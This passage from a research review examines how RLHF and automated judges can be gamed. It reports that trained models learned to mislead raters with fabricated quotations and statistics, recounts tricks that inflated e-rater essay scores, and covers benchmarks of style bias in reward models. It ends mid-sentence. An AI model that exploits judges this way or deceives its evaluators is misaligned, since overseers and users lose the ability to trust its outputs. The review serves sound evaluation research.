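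Training a model on human preferences could teach it to argue convincingly for wrong answers if people accept such arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards came from automated stand-ins for human raters. For the stories, they used two reward models, a general one fitted to users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a chatbot comparison site, and a specialised one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because human raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

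The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to check the answers. The readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the readers and students approved more of the answers.

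| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. With the specialised reward model, the readers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

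The models had learned more than a pleasing style. Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. Afterwards, they were more consistent and backed by invented quotations and statistics that readers found convincing. The faulty programs became harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. These harmful changes were in substance, so a check for length or headings would miss them.

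Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training script cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable. The reward models didn't see the stories at all, so they couldn't reward correct answers, and the policy couldn't learn to give them. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

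When Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the general reward model the full stories and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the stories still cut, accuracy stayed near chance. Wen's side defended the cuts, arguing that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other ways to check an argument. Chandna's team didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

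The critique changes the explanation for the result more than the result itself. People did accept more of the wrong answers, even when they could see the story. But the experiment shows what can happen when the judge can't check substance, so that correctness has almost no effective weight in its judgments. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The corrected run fits this explanation, because accuracy improved once the policy could find the right answer and the judge could recognise it. A revision pipeline would come close to the original conditions if its judge had to assess claims about a document it couldn't see.

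*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence that training for approval can make answers more misleading. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received an evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and statements that were true but misleading. The rise in vague qualifiers shows that answers can become more pleasing without becoming more assertive.

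### Which biases a judge can inherit

A judge can learn a bias from human ratings only if the text it reads contains the feature that swayed the raters. Handwriting, a student's looks and an earlier talk can't influence a judge that reads only typed answers. Information about the author can still influence it if that information appears in the text, just as the name Descartes influenced the students in Oppenheimer's study.

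Other human rating errors depend on how people work. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* presents evidence that raters' scores drift towards those they gave to preceding essays. An automated judge that scores each answer in a separate call has no preceding answer to influence it. A rater's strictness also matters less in comparisons, because a harsh rater marks both answers down. These habits can still add noise to the labels.

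A judge is most likely to inherit biases that many raters share and that concern visible features of the text, such as a preference for correct spelling, longer answers or arguments that look well supported. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove these biases. In a revision pipeline, the preference for correct spelling will matter little if nearly every rewrite is spelled correctly, but the other two can matter more because versions can differ a great deal in length and in how well supported they look.

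A judge can also develop a bias that its raters never had. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a review that found highly rated essays typically contain more sophisticated vocabulary. A model fitted to those ratings could learn to reward long words, even though Oppenheimer's readers marked texts down when he added long words. The same could happen with length. Fleckenstein and colleagues mention that, on essays from a US national writing test, standard versions of the scoring program e-rater gave length even more weight than the human raters did.

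## How essay-scoring software was gamed

People have tried to fool essay-scoring software for more than twenty years, and in several tests human readers marked the same essays. Comparing their marks with the software's shows whether a high machine score came from good writing or from features the program happened to count. None of these essays came from a revision pipeline, so the tests are evidence about automated judges, not about revision. But writers who learned what the software rewards changed their essays to suit it, and training a model against an automated judge can change the model's writing in the same way.

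### Trins and proxes

In 1966 Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program, called a trait that readers value a "trin" and its countable proxy a "prox". One of his examples was diction. A computer couldn't judge whether a word suited its context, but it could count the words in an essay that weren't on a list of common words. Students with good diction probably use more uncommon words, so this count could serve as a prox.

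In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) compares a prox to the books in someone's house. Full shelves suggest the owner is well read, but decorators can buy books by the foot. Similarly, a student can memorize a list of rare words without learning to choose words well.

Testing specialists now call the ability that a test is meant to measure its "construct". A construct-irrelevant feature affects the score but is not part of that ability. Which features are irrelevant depends on the test, so spelling is irrelevant in a test of reasoning but relevant in a spelling test.

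### How e-rater scores an essay

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, has used e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features.

| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Rate of errors or weaknesses of each kind |
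| Organization | Presence of an introduction, a thesis, three supported main points and a conclusion |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | Rarity of the words |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Similarity of the words to those in earlier essays on the same question |

The program standardizes each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then combines the ten results, z₁ to z₁₀, using a fixed weight, w, for each:

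score = m + k·(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The constants m and k give the machine's scores the same average and spread as one human rater's. The weights can come from a statistical fit to human marks or from expert judgement. In the models Attali and Burstein fitted, organization and development had the largest weights, and the two topic features together averaged 15%.

This formula does not check whether an essay makes sense. A high value on one feature makes up for a low value on another, so an essay without an argument can still score well if it has long words and all the expected parts.

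Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of length, but length still affects them. The program calculates an error rate by adding one to the number of errors and dividing by the number of words. A 500-word essay with one grammar error therefore has an adjusted rate of 0.4% (2/500), which is better than the 0.5% (1/200) of a flawless 200-word essay. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, includes a study of a later version that measures organization as the number of parts in an essay. Multiplying that number by the average length of a part gives roughly the length of the essay.

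On ordinary essays, e-rater's scores agreed with a human rater's at least as often as another human rater's did in nearly every set that Attali and Burstein tested. When almost 2,000 school students each wrote two essays, e-rater's scores were about as consistent across the two essays as the average of two human raters (correlations of 0.59 and 0.58). But Attali and Burstein also point out that a program that scored essays only by length would agree with human raters almost as well as human raters agree with each other, and nobody would call it a valid test of writing.

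The topic features show why agreement with human marks can mislead. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, e-rater's correlation with human marks on one type of GRE essay was 0.80 with these features and 0.79 without them. On the other type, it was 0.79 with them and 0.76 without. ETS left them out for the GRE, so it no longer had to fit a new model for every question. The study behind this decision concluded that human raters hadn't given much weight to content. Another possibility is that students with more to say also wrote longer and better organized essays, so the topic features added little to the prediction. In that case, the program could do without them only as long as nobody tried to write a well-organized essay without content.

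### The 2001 challenge

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writers to try to fool the essay-scoring program e-rater. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and specialists in writing assessment. The researchers gave them a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they asked the writers for one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained readers then marked the 63 essays from 1 to 6 without knowing what each writer had intended. The study used an older version of e-rater, which had more than 60 features.

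Wendler and Bridgeman give the results:

| Measure | Two human readers | E-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

The same researchers had also compared scores on essays that about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote in good faith. Human readers were within a point of each other on 99% of those essays, and e-rater was within a point of a human reader on 93%. Agreement on the trick essays was therefore 7 percentage points lower between human readers and 28 percentage points lower between e-rater and the readers.

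Writers succeeded more often at raising e-rater's score than at lowering it. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Six of these scored only half a point too high, which could be ordinary disagreement, but the other 20 scored at least a point too high, including three that were off by three points or more. Of the 24 essays meant to score too low, only 10 did.

The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat one paragraph after rewording its first sentence, changing a few key words and reordering the other sentences. Writers also succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that in some essays with top machine marks, the writers simply agreed with an argument they were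 supposed to analyse. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored lower than they deserved.

These writers had expert knowledge and a description of the program, so their success rate is weak evidence of what an unprepared student could do. But students can get that knowledge from coaching, and NCTE warned that machine scoring would separate students by whether they knew the tricks. A model in training can learn the tricks from its rewards alone.

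### Rare words and nonsense essays

In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) tested a strategy students could realistically use, which was to memorize a list of impressive synonyms. They had a program replace up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer ones. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change, and only a fraction went up.

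Perelman objects that replacing 5% of the words changes only ten words in a 200-word essay. If each replacement is four letters longer, the average word length rises by just 0.2 letters. The experiment is good evidence that a few fancy words won't help much, but it doesn't show what happens when a writer uses them throughout.

In 2014, Perelman and three students at MIT and Harvard built the BABEL Generator in four weekly meetings. It takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words. One essay includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS website where students could pay to have practice GRE essays marked by e-rater. He made some of them longer by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs.

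None of the 38 essays scored below 4, and 16 received the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 had 950 to 999 words, just under the program's limit of 1,000. This suggests that length helped, but Perelman doesn't give the lengths of the other 22, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He also mentions that several early scoring programs gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

Cahill and colleagues at ETS confirmed the basic result on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for five writing tasks, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. None of its existing warning flags went off. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks. Scores hardly changed on the fourth task, an essay for trainee teachers, and didn't change at all on the fifth, in which learners of English compare two sources.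 Nearly all the nonsense essays for that task still got a 5.

Cahill and colleagues explain that the program adds up feature values without considering how unusual they are. The vocabulary values of the BABEL essays didn't overlap at all with those of real essays that got similar scores. A human reader would take such a difference as a warning, but the formula gives more points for rarer words. Fitting the formula to real essays couldn't prevent this, because real students don't write that way.

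### Memorized text in real tests

Machine and human marks also diverged in the GRE itself. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a study in which essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters, on a task that asks students to argue for a position. Perelman quotes the size of the gap as 0.60 standard deviations. It was slightly larger in a later set of essays from 2009 and 2010:

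| Location of test centre | Human average | E-rater average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| South Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

Brent Bridgeman and two ETS colleagues, who carried out the first study, suggest that coaching may be the cause. Schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorize long passages of general-purpose text. Human raters would mark an essay down if these passages strayed from the question, but e-rater would give credit for their grammar and structure. The lack of a gap in Taiwan, where the main language is the same, fits this explanation. So does the smaller gap on the GRE's other task, in which students analyse a given argument, because general-purpose text is harder to use there.

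A second ETS team looked for the cause in the scoring itself. On the first task, essays from mainland China were longer than average and scored higher for organization and vocabulary, but they also contained more language errors. After expert raters re-marked the essays with the largest differences, the team concluded that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, add that human raters appeared to apply conditional rules. A rater might, for example, refuse to give more than a 3 to any essay full of errors, whereas e-rater's formula allows enough length and organization to make up for them.

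Perelman suggests that another factor may be that e-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the". But students in Taiwan would presumably make similar errors, which is a problem for this explanation. The other two explanations can both be true. A memorized introduction makes an essay longer and better organized, while the sentences the student writes around it still contain errors.

Human raters may notice coaching that a program would reward. Perelman cites a case at Brooklyn College where readers found a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

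### Flags and check scores

ETS responded in part by adding flags that send suspicious essays to a human reader instead of giving them a machine score. Later versions of e-rater checked for off-topic text, unusual length, and heavy repetition, the last of which would catch the most successful trick of 2001. Wendler and Bridgeman report that, in a large set of GRE essays, the flags caught at least 93% of those that human raters had scored zero.

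The length flag also caught good essays. It was originally set at 800 words, but most of the essays it flagged had fewer than 1,000, and of these, 35% on one task and 74% on the other had earned the top mark. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words. It also introduced software that compares essays to find shared passages. To make memorized answers harder to use, it introduced questions with narrower instructions, such as asking students to examine an argument's unstated assumptions.

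Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to tell nonsense essays generated by BABEL from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests to see how often it would wrongly flag a student's essay. It flagged 90, according to the counts for the five tasks (the paper's abstract gives 76, which is the count for one task). Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

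Perelman calls the flag for BABEL essays a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, since nobody can use the BABEL Generator in an exam room. He built the generator to show that e-rater ignores meaning, and the flag doesn't change that. He thinks students will instead learn to inflate their prose and memorize long words, and that the flag almost certainly won't catch them. Cahill and colleagues accept that no student would write a BABEL essay and that an essay with only some nonsense would be harder to detect, but they doubt that it would fool e-rater as well, citing Bejar's experiment.

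Neither test is conclusive, because a coached student's essay would fall somewhere between Bejar's essays, which had at most one word in twenty changed, and BABEL's, which are nonsense throughout. Cahill and colleagues tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from real ones almost completely on one task, but much less well on the task of comparing two sources, where the new version of e-rater had also failed to lower any scores.

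The check score is a stronger defence because it removes most of the reward for fooling the machine. A human rater marks the essay, and e-rater scores it separately. If the two scores are within half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person marks the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human marks. A writer who fools e-rater therefore gains only a second human reading. ETS expected 41% of essays on one GRE task and 47% on the other to need that second reading.

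Average accuracy wasn't the main reason for choosing this design. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing section twice. The researchers checked how often each scoring method's score was within half a point of the human score from the other sitting.

| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 72.9% |
| One human rater, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
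| Two human raters | 76.6% |
| Average of one human rater and e-rater | 77.7% |

Averaging e-rater's score with the human score gave the best predictions. In 2008, ETS still chose to use e-rater only as a check on human scores, because averaging would have carried e-rater's errors for particular groups into students' results. Besides the gap for test takers from mainland China, e-rater gave African American test takers somewhat lower scores than human raters did on the argument task.

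The stricter design may not have lasted. Perelman quotes an ETS web page from 2020, according to which the final score is the average of the human and machine scores when the two closely agree. Under that rule, a student could gain a little by fooling e-rater, at most a quarter of a point if "closely" still meant within half a point.

Both designs need a human mark for every essay. A revision pipeline that relies on an automated judge usually has no human mark for each answer, so it is closer to the case Powers and colleagues warned about in 2001, where the program is the only scorer.

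### Scorers built on language models

Replacing hand-built features with a language model hasn't always removed the old weaknesses. In 2025, Ravindran and Choi tested a scorer built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Repeating an entire response raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, ran the same test on a newer system and got the opposite result.

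Their system marks answers to questions about difficult work or study situations, such as how two friends leading a group project could have involved the rest of the group. It is meant to assess skills like collaboration, so writing quality should not affect the score. Models from the GPT-5 series first look for relevant behaviours in the answer, and a conventional statistical model then converts their findings into a score from 1 to 5.

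The ETS patent *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019) describes a general method of scoring a set of responses, altering each one in the same way, and scoring them again. Walsh and Ivan applied it to 545 real answers averaging 54 words. The last column gives the change in score in standard deviations.

| Change to the answers | Average score | Effect |
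|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Rewrite at the reading level of a US third-grader | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewrite at the reading level of a first-year college student | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Swap in an answer about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
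| Swap in an answer about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Length alone no longer raises scores in this system. Adding the summary of the scenario made answers 77% longer without affecting the average score, and repetition lowered it. Spelling errors hardly reduced the average until the researchers had corrupted more than 30% of the characters, at which point a person could barely read the text.

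A slight preference for complex wording remains. Walsh and Ivan call the effect of reading level very small or negligible for versions up to about six school grades apart, but across the full ten-grade range, average scores rose almost steadily with reading level, from 2.89 to 3.22. Some of the difference may come from lost content, since a language model rewrote the texts and the simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words. A preference for elaborate wording would still be a construct-irrelevant bias here, and it contrasts with the preference for simpler wording that Oppenheimer found in human readers.

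Memorized text still raises scores somewhat. Adding the stock phrase "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" raised the average score by 0.17 points. The spread of scores also narrowed, which may mean that weak answers gained the most. Walsh and Ivan point out that the phrase is somewhat relevant, so part of the increase could be fair, but a student could add it to almost any answer without thinking about the question.

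The off-topic answers are further evidence of this weakness. They lost much less if they were written for a question that tested the same skill, and only 13% of those answers got the lowest possible score. A student who had memorized one good answer about collaboration could expect some credit for it on every collaboration question. Coached GRE essays seem to have exploited the same weakness in e-rater, although this scorer's penalty for irrelevance is large enough that most students would do better with an honest attempt.

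These results may not apply to other language-model scorers. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied a single system designed to ignore style. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three programs for marking short answers, in which vulnerability to padding, copied question words and academic vocabulary varied greatly and couldn't be predicted from a program's design alone. Many LLM judges are also instructed to reward clarity and organization, as in the five-point prompt that Yuan and colleagues used, so style can affect their scores more directly.

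A gain of 0.17 points on a five-point scale is small for a student but can matter more in training. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if the answers in a group are otherwise equally good, the same gain could teach a policy to add the stock phrase.

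## Tests that change an answer's style and keep its content

Researchers also test LLM judges and reward models with the method Walsh and Ivan used, usually by having a language model rewrite an answer so that only one surface feature changes. These counterfactual tests measure judges' preferences, not the effects of revision, but a judge in a revision pipeline often also chooses between two versions of one answer.

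### How the tests work

The simplest test compares an answer with a restyled copy. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a judge compares a plain factual answer with the same answer after a bullet point and picks the more faithful one. A bullet can't make a statement more faithful, so a consistent choice shows a stylistic preference. But the size of the effect depends on the length of the text after the bullet, and the two versions always appear in the same order, so a preference for one position could be mistaken for a preference about bullets.

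Most studies take a pair of answers, one better than the other, and make the worse one more attractive. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, adds typeset equations and step headings to wrong maths answers and puts correct ones in plain text. Changing both answers makes the test more sensitive, but it can't show whether the judge favoured the formatting or penalised its absence.

Studies also differ in how they score the judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) measured how often verdicts stayed the same after a change. On that measure, a judge that is always wrong can look perfectly robust. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore required the judge to be right both before and after the change. When the order of two answers was swapped, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict for 81% of pairs but the right one both times for only 61%.

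Some papers search for text that fools judges outright, but an ordinary rewrite is unlikely to contain it.

### RM-Bench

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both for most prompts, so the two don't reflect different writers' habits. For the general questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors to make the incorrect answers. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect.

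These original answers are detailed and use Markdown, the simple code for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then produced a detailed version without Markdown and a short summary of it. Crossing the three styles of the correct answer with the three styles of the wrong one gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
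| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for elaborate answers helps the reward model choose the right answer in the easy comparisons but favors the wrong answer in the hard ones. A model that judged only correctness would do equally well on both.

Correctness can have little effect on a reward model's score. One model gave 4.48 to a sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised it to 4.66.

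The table gives the accuracy of several reward models. Guessing would score 50%. The last row comes from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a new reward model on a public preference dataset.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
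| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained in 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much style affects the Gemma model's scores, assuming that the difference between the scores of the correct and wrong answers is normally distributed with the same spread in all three splits. The average difference is then 0.54 standard deviations when the styles match, 1.16 when the correct answer is more elaborate and −0.19 when the wrong answer is. Style therefore shifts the difference by about 0.67 standard deviations, somewhat more than correctness does.

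Style has the most influence where the judge can't recognise errors. The Skywork model averaged 61% on maths and 55% on code over all nine comparisons, but only 28% and 31% on the hard ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which style decides most of the selection when the effective weight on substance is low.

SOLAR does better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so it seems to prefer plainer answers. The easy split is needed to reveal this preference, because a model that always chose the shorter, plainer answer would get every hard comparison right without assessing the content.

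*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench's hard split. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the original RM-Bench paper, which gives RM-Mistral-7B 34.9% instead of 44.6%, possibly because the two papers average results differently. The five models averaged only 33% on a second test, built from people's recorded preferences in cases where style favored the response they rejected. The model that did best on the RM-Bench split, a small one from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored 60% there and 23% on the second test. Resistance to style in RM-Bench's artificial pairs may therefore not carry over to real conversations, although the second test relies on people's preferences instead of verified answers.

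### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou, Huang and colleagues separated the effects of individual features in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. As Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, they took 500 pairs of answers with human preferences for each feature. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong:

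flip rate = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before)

The table shows some of the results. The last three judges are specialised. Prometheus is a language model fine-tuned for judging, and the Skywork models are reward models.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Concrete detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
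| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

These rates overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts would change after any rewrite. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, which also include the order of the answers and mentions of race and gender, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1,087 verdicts go from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. For the newer Skywork model in the table, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that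 could be due to chance.

A judge can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still be swayed by style. Zhou and colleagues point to a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI that was as accurate as the newer Skywork model on the original pairs, but whose overall flip rate was twice as high. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the strongest judges of late 2026.

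### Longer answers

Li and colleagues tested the effect of length with 2,092 questions in subjects such as medicine, law and maths. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a wrong answer containing one planted error, then expanded it to about twice its length, while the correct answer stayed unchanged. In a separate test, GPT-4o made both the correct and the wrong answers more formal and authoritative in tone, keeping their length within 20% of the original.

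| Judge | Right on plain and polished pairs | Right on plain and padded pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 31.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 31.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 10.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 0.8 points |

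GPT-4o was right on both the plain and polished forms of 90.3% of the pairs, so it was right on at least that share of the plain pairs. Padding the wrong answer must therefore have changed its verdict from right to wrong on at least 28% of all pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that minimum is below 1%. LLM judges therefore need not prefer longer answers, at least when the answers are a few sentences long and one contains a definite error.

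### When shorter wrong answers win

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems in *One Bias After Another* (March 2026). A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased judge should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether it sees the original or the expanded version.

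An older reward model built on the DeBERTa language model often chose the correct solution when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, sometimes preferring a shorter wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the preference for long answers from the training data. Three of the five models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, as Wang and colleagues describe.

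Another possible explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B introduced mistakes or confusing steps when it expanded its solutions, which a good judge would be right to penalise. The results also cover only maths, where extra words seldom help once the working is complete.

The bias is easy to miss in ordinary data, where longer answers often have more content and a judge can value the content while disliking the extra words. For one of the newer models, rewards still had a correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. Someone looking only at that correlation would conclude that the model favours long answers.

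JudgeBiasBench could miss a bias toward short answers, because its length test always lengthens the worse answer and shortens the better one. These changes push a judge that favors short answers toward the better answer, so its low flip rate may partly reflect that bias. To distinguish it from a neutral judge, a test also needs pairs in which the better answer is longer, as in RM-Bench.

In a revision pipeline, a judge with a reversed bias would favour rewrites that cut explanations. Developers who worry about padding might see these rewrites as improvements, but readers could lose steps they need.

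### Headings, bold type and polish

Formatting affected the better judges in JudgeBiasBench more consistently than tone did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flip rate was 22% for formatting and 6% for an assertive tone. The newer Skywork reward model had almost the same rates, although its formatting rate was less than half that of the older Skywork model. In a typical formatting rewrite from *VoirDire* (2026), an answer about night and day gains a title, emojis and bold type for "Earth's rotation" and "daylight", while its first sentences keep the same wording.

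Polish seems to matter much less in Li and colleagues' results, where six of the seven judges were right on both the plain and polished versions of at least 90% of pairs. GPT-4o polished both answers in each pair, so the test shows that judges can still find the error when both texts sound authoritative. The results don't cover pairs in which only the wrong answer was polished, which would be closer to a choice between a draft and its rewrite.

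In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one-sided polish on research ideas. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision, more confidence or claims of novelty. Others changed the substance by removing support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information.

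Four general-purpose judges rated the ideas. On average, changing only the presentation moved a score by 0.57 points compared with a simple paraphrase. This figure ignores direction, so it includes random variation as well as bias. Clarity ratings changed most, by 1.19 points, but style can affect how clear an idea is. Feasibility ratings changed by 0.70 points, even though style shouldn't make an experiment more feasible.

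On average, the judges gave the idea with better substance a higher score in 50% of direct tests. They preferred it in 55% of tests where the weaker idea was presented more persuasively. A tie counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that the judges were guessing. Results also varied widely between judges. Without any background reading, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the plain, stronger idea in 94% of the second set of tests, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1%. Leaving Llama out raises the two averages to 62% and 70%.

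Giving the judges abstracts of related papers reduced the effect of style from 0.73 to 0.32 points, but the share of better ideas they recognised also fell, from 54% to 44%. Their scores had become less sensitive to both style and substance. Low sensitivity to style is therefore an improvement only if the judge can still tell good content from bad.

Small changes in scores can matter when a pipeline keeps only the best candidates. Ji and colleagues compared the ranking of all 600 ideas in one style with the plain ranking, and found that changing the style replaced 4.6% of the ideas in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30. The 600 ideas differed more in substance than rewrites of a single answer usually do.

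Reward models may also respond to the general style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues checked whether rewards for 4,800 responses varied with how typical each response was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This wasn't a controlled test, so differences in content could explain part of the correlations. If the effect is real, a rewrite could win partly because its reviser writes in a style the judge has learned to reward.

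### Confident and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested hedging with a very small change. They compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...", using questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a capable reward model should rank the four possible responses in this order:

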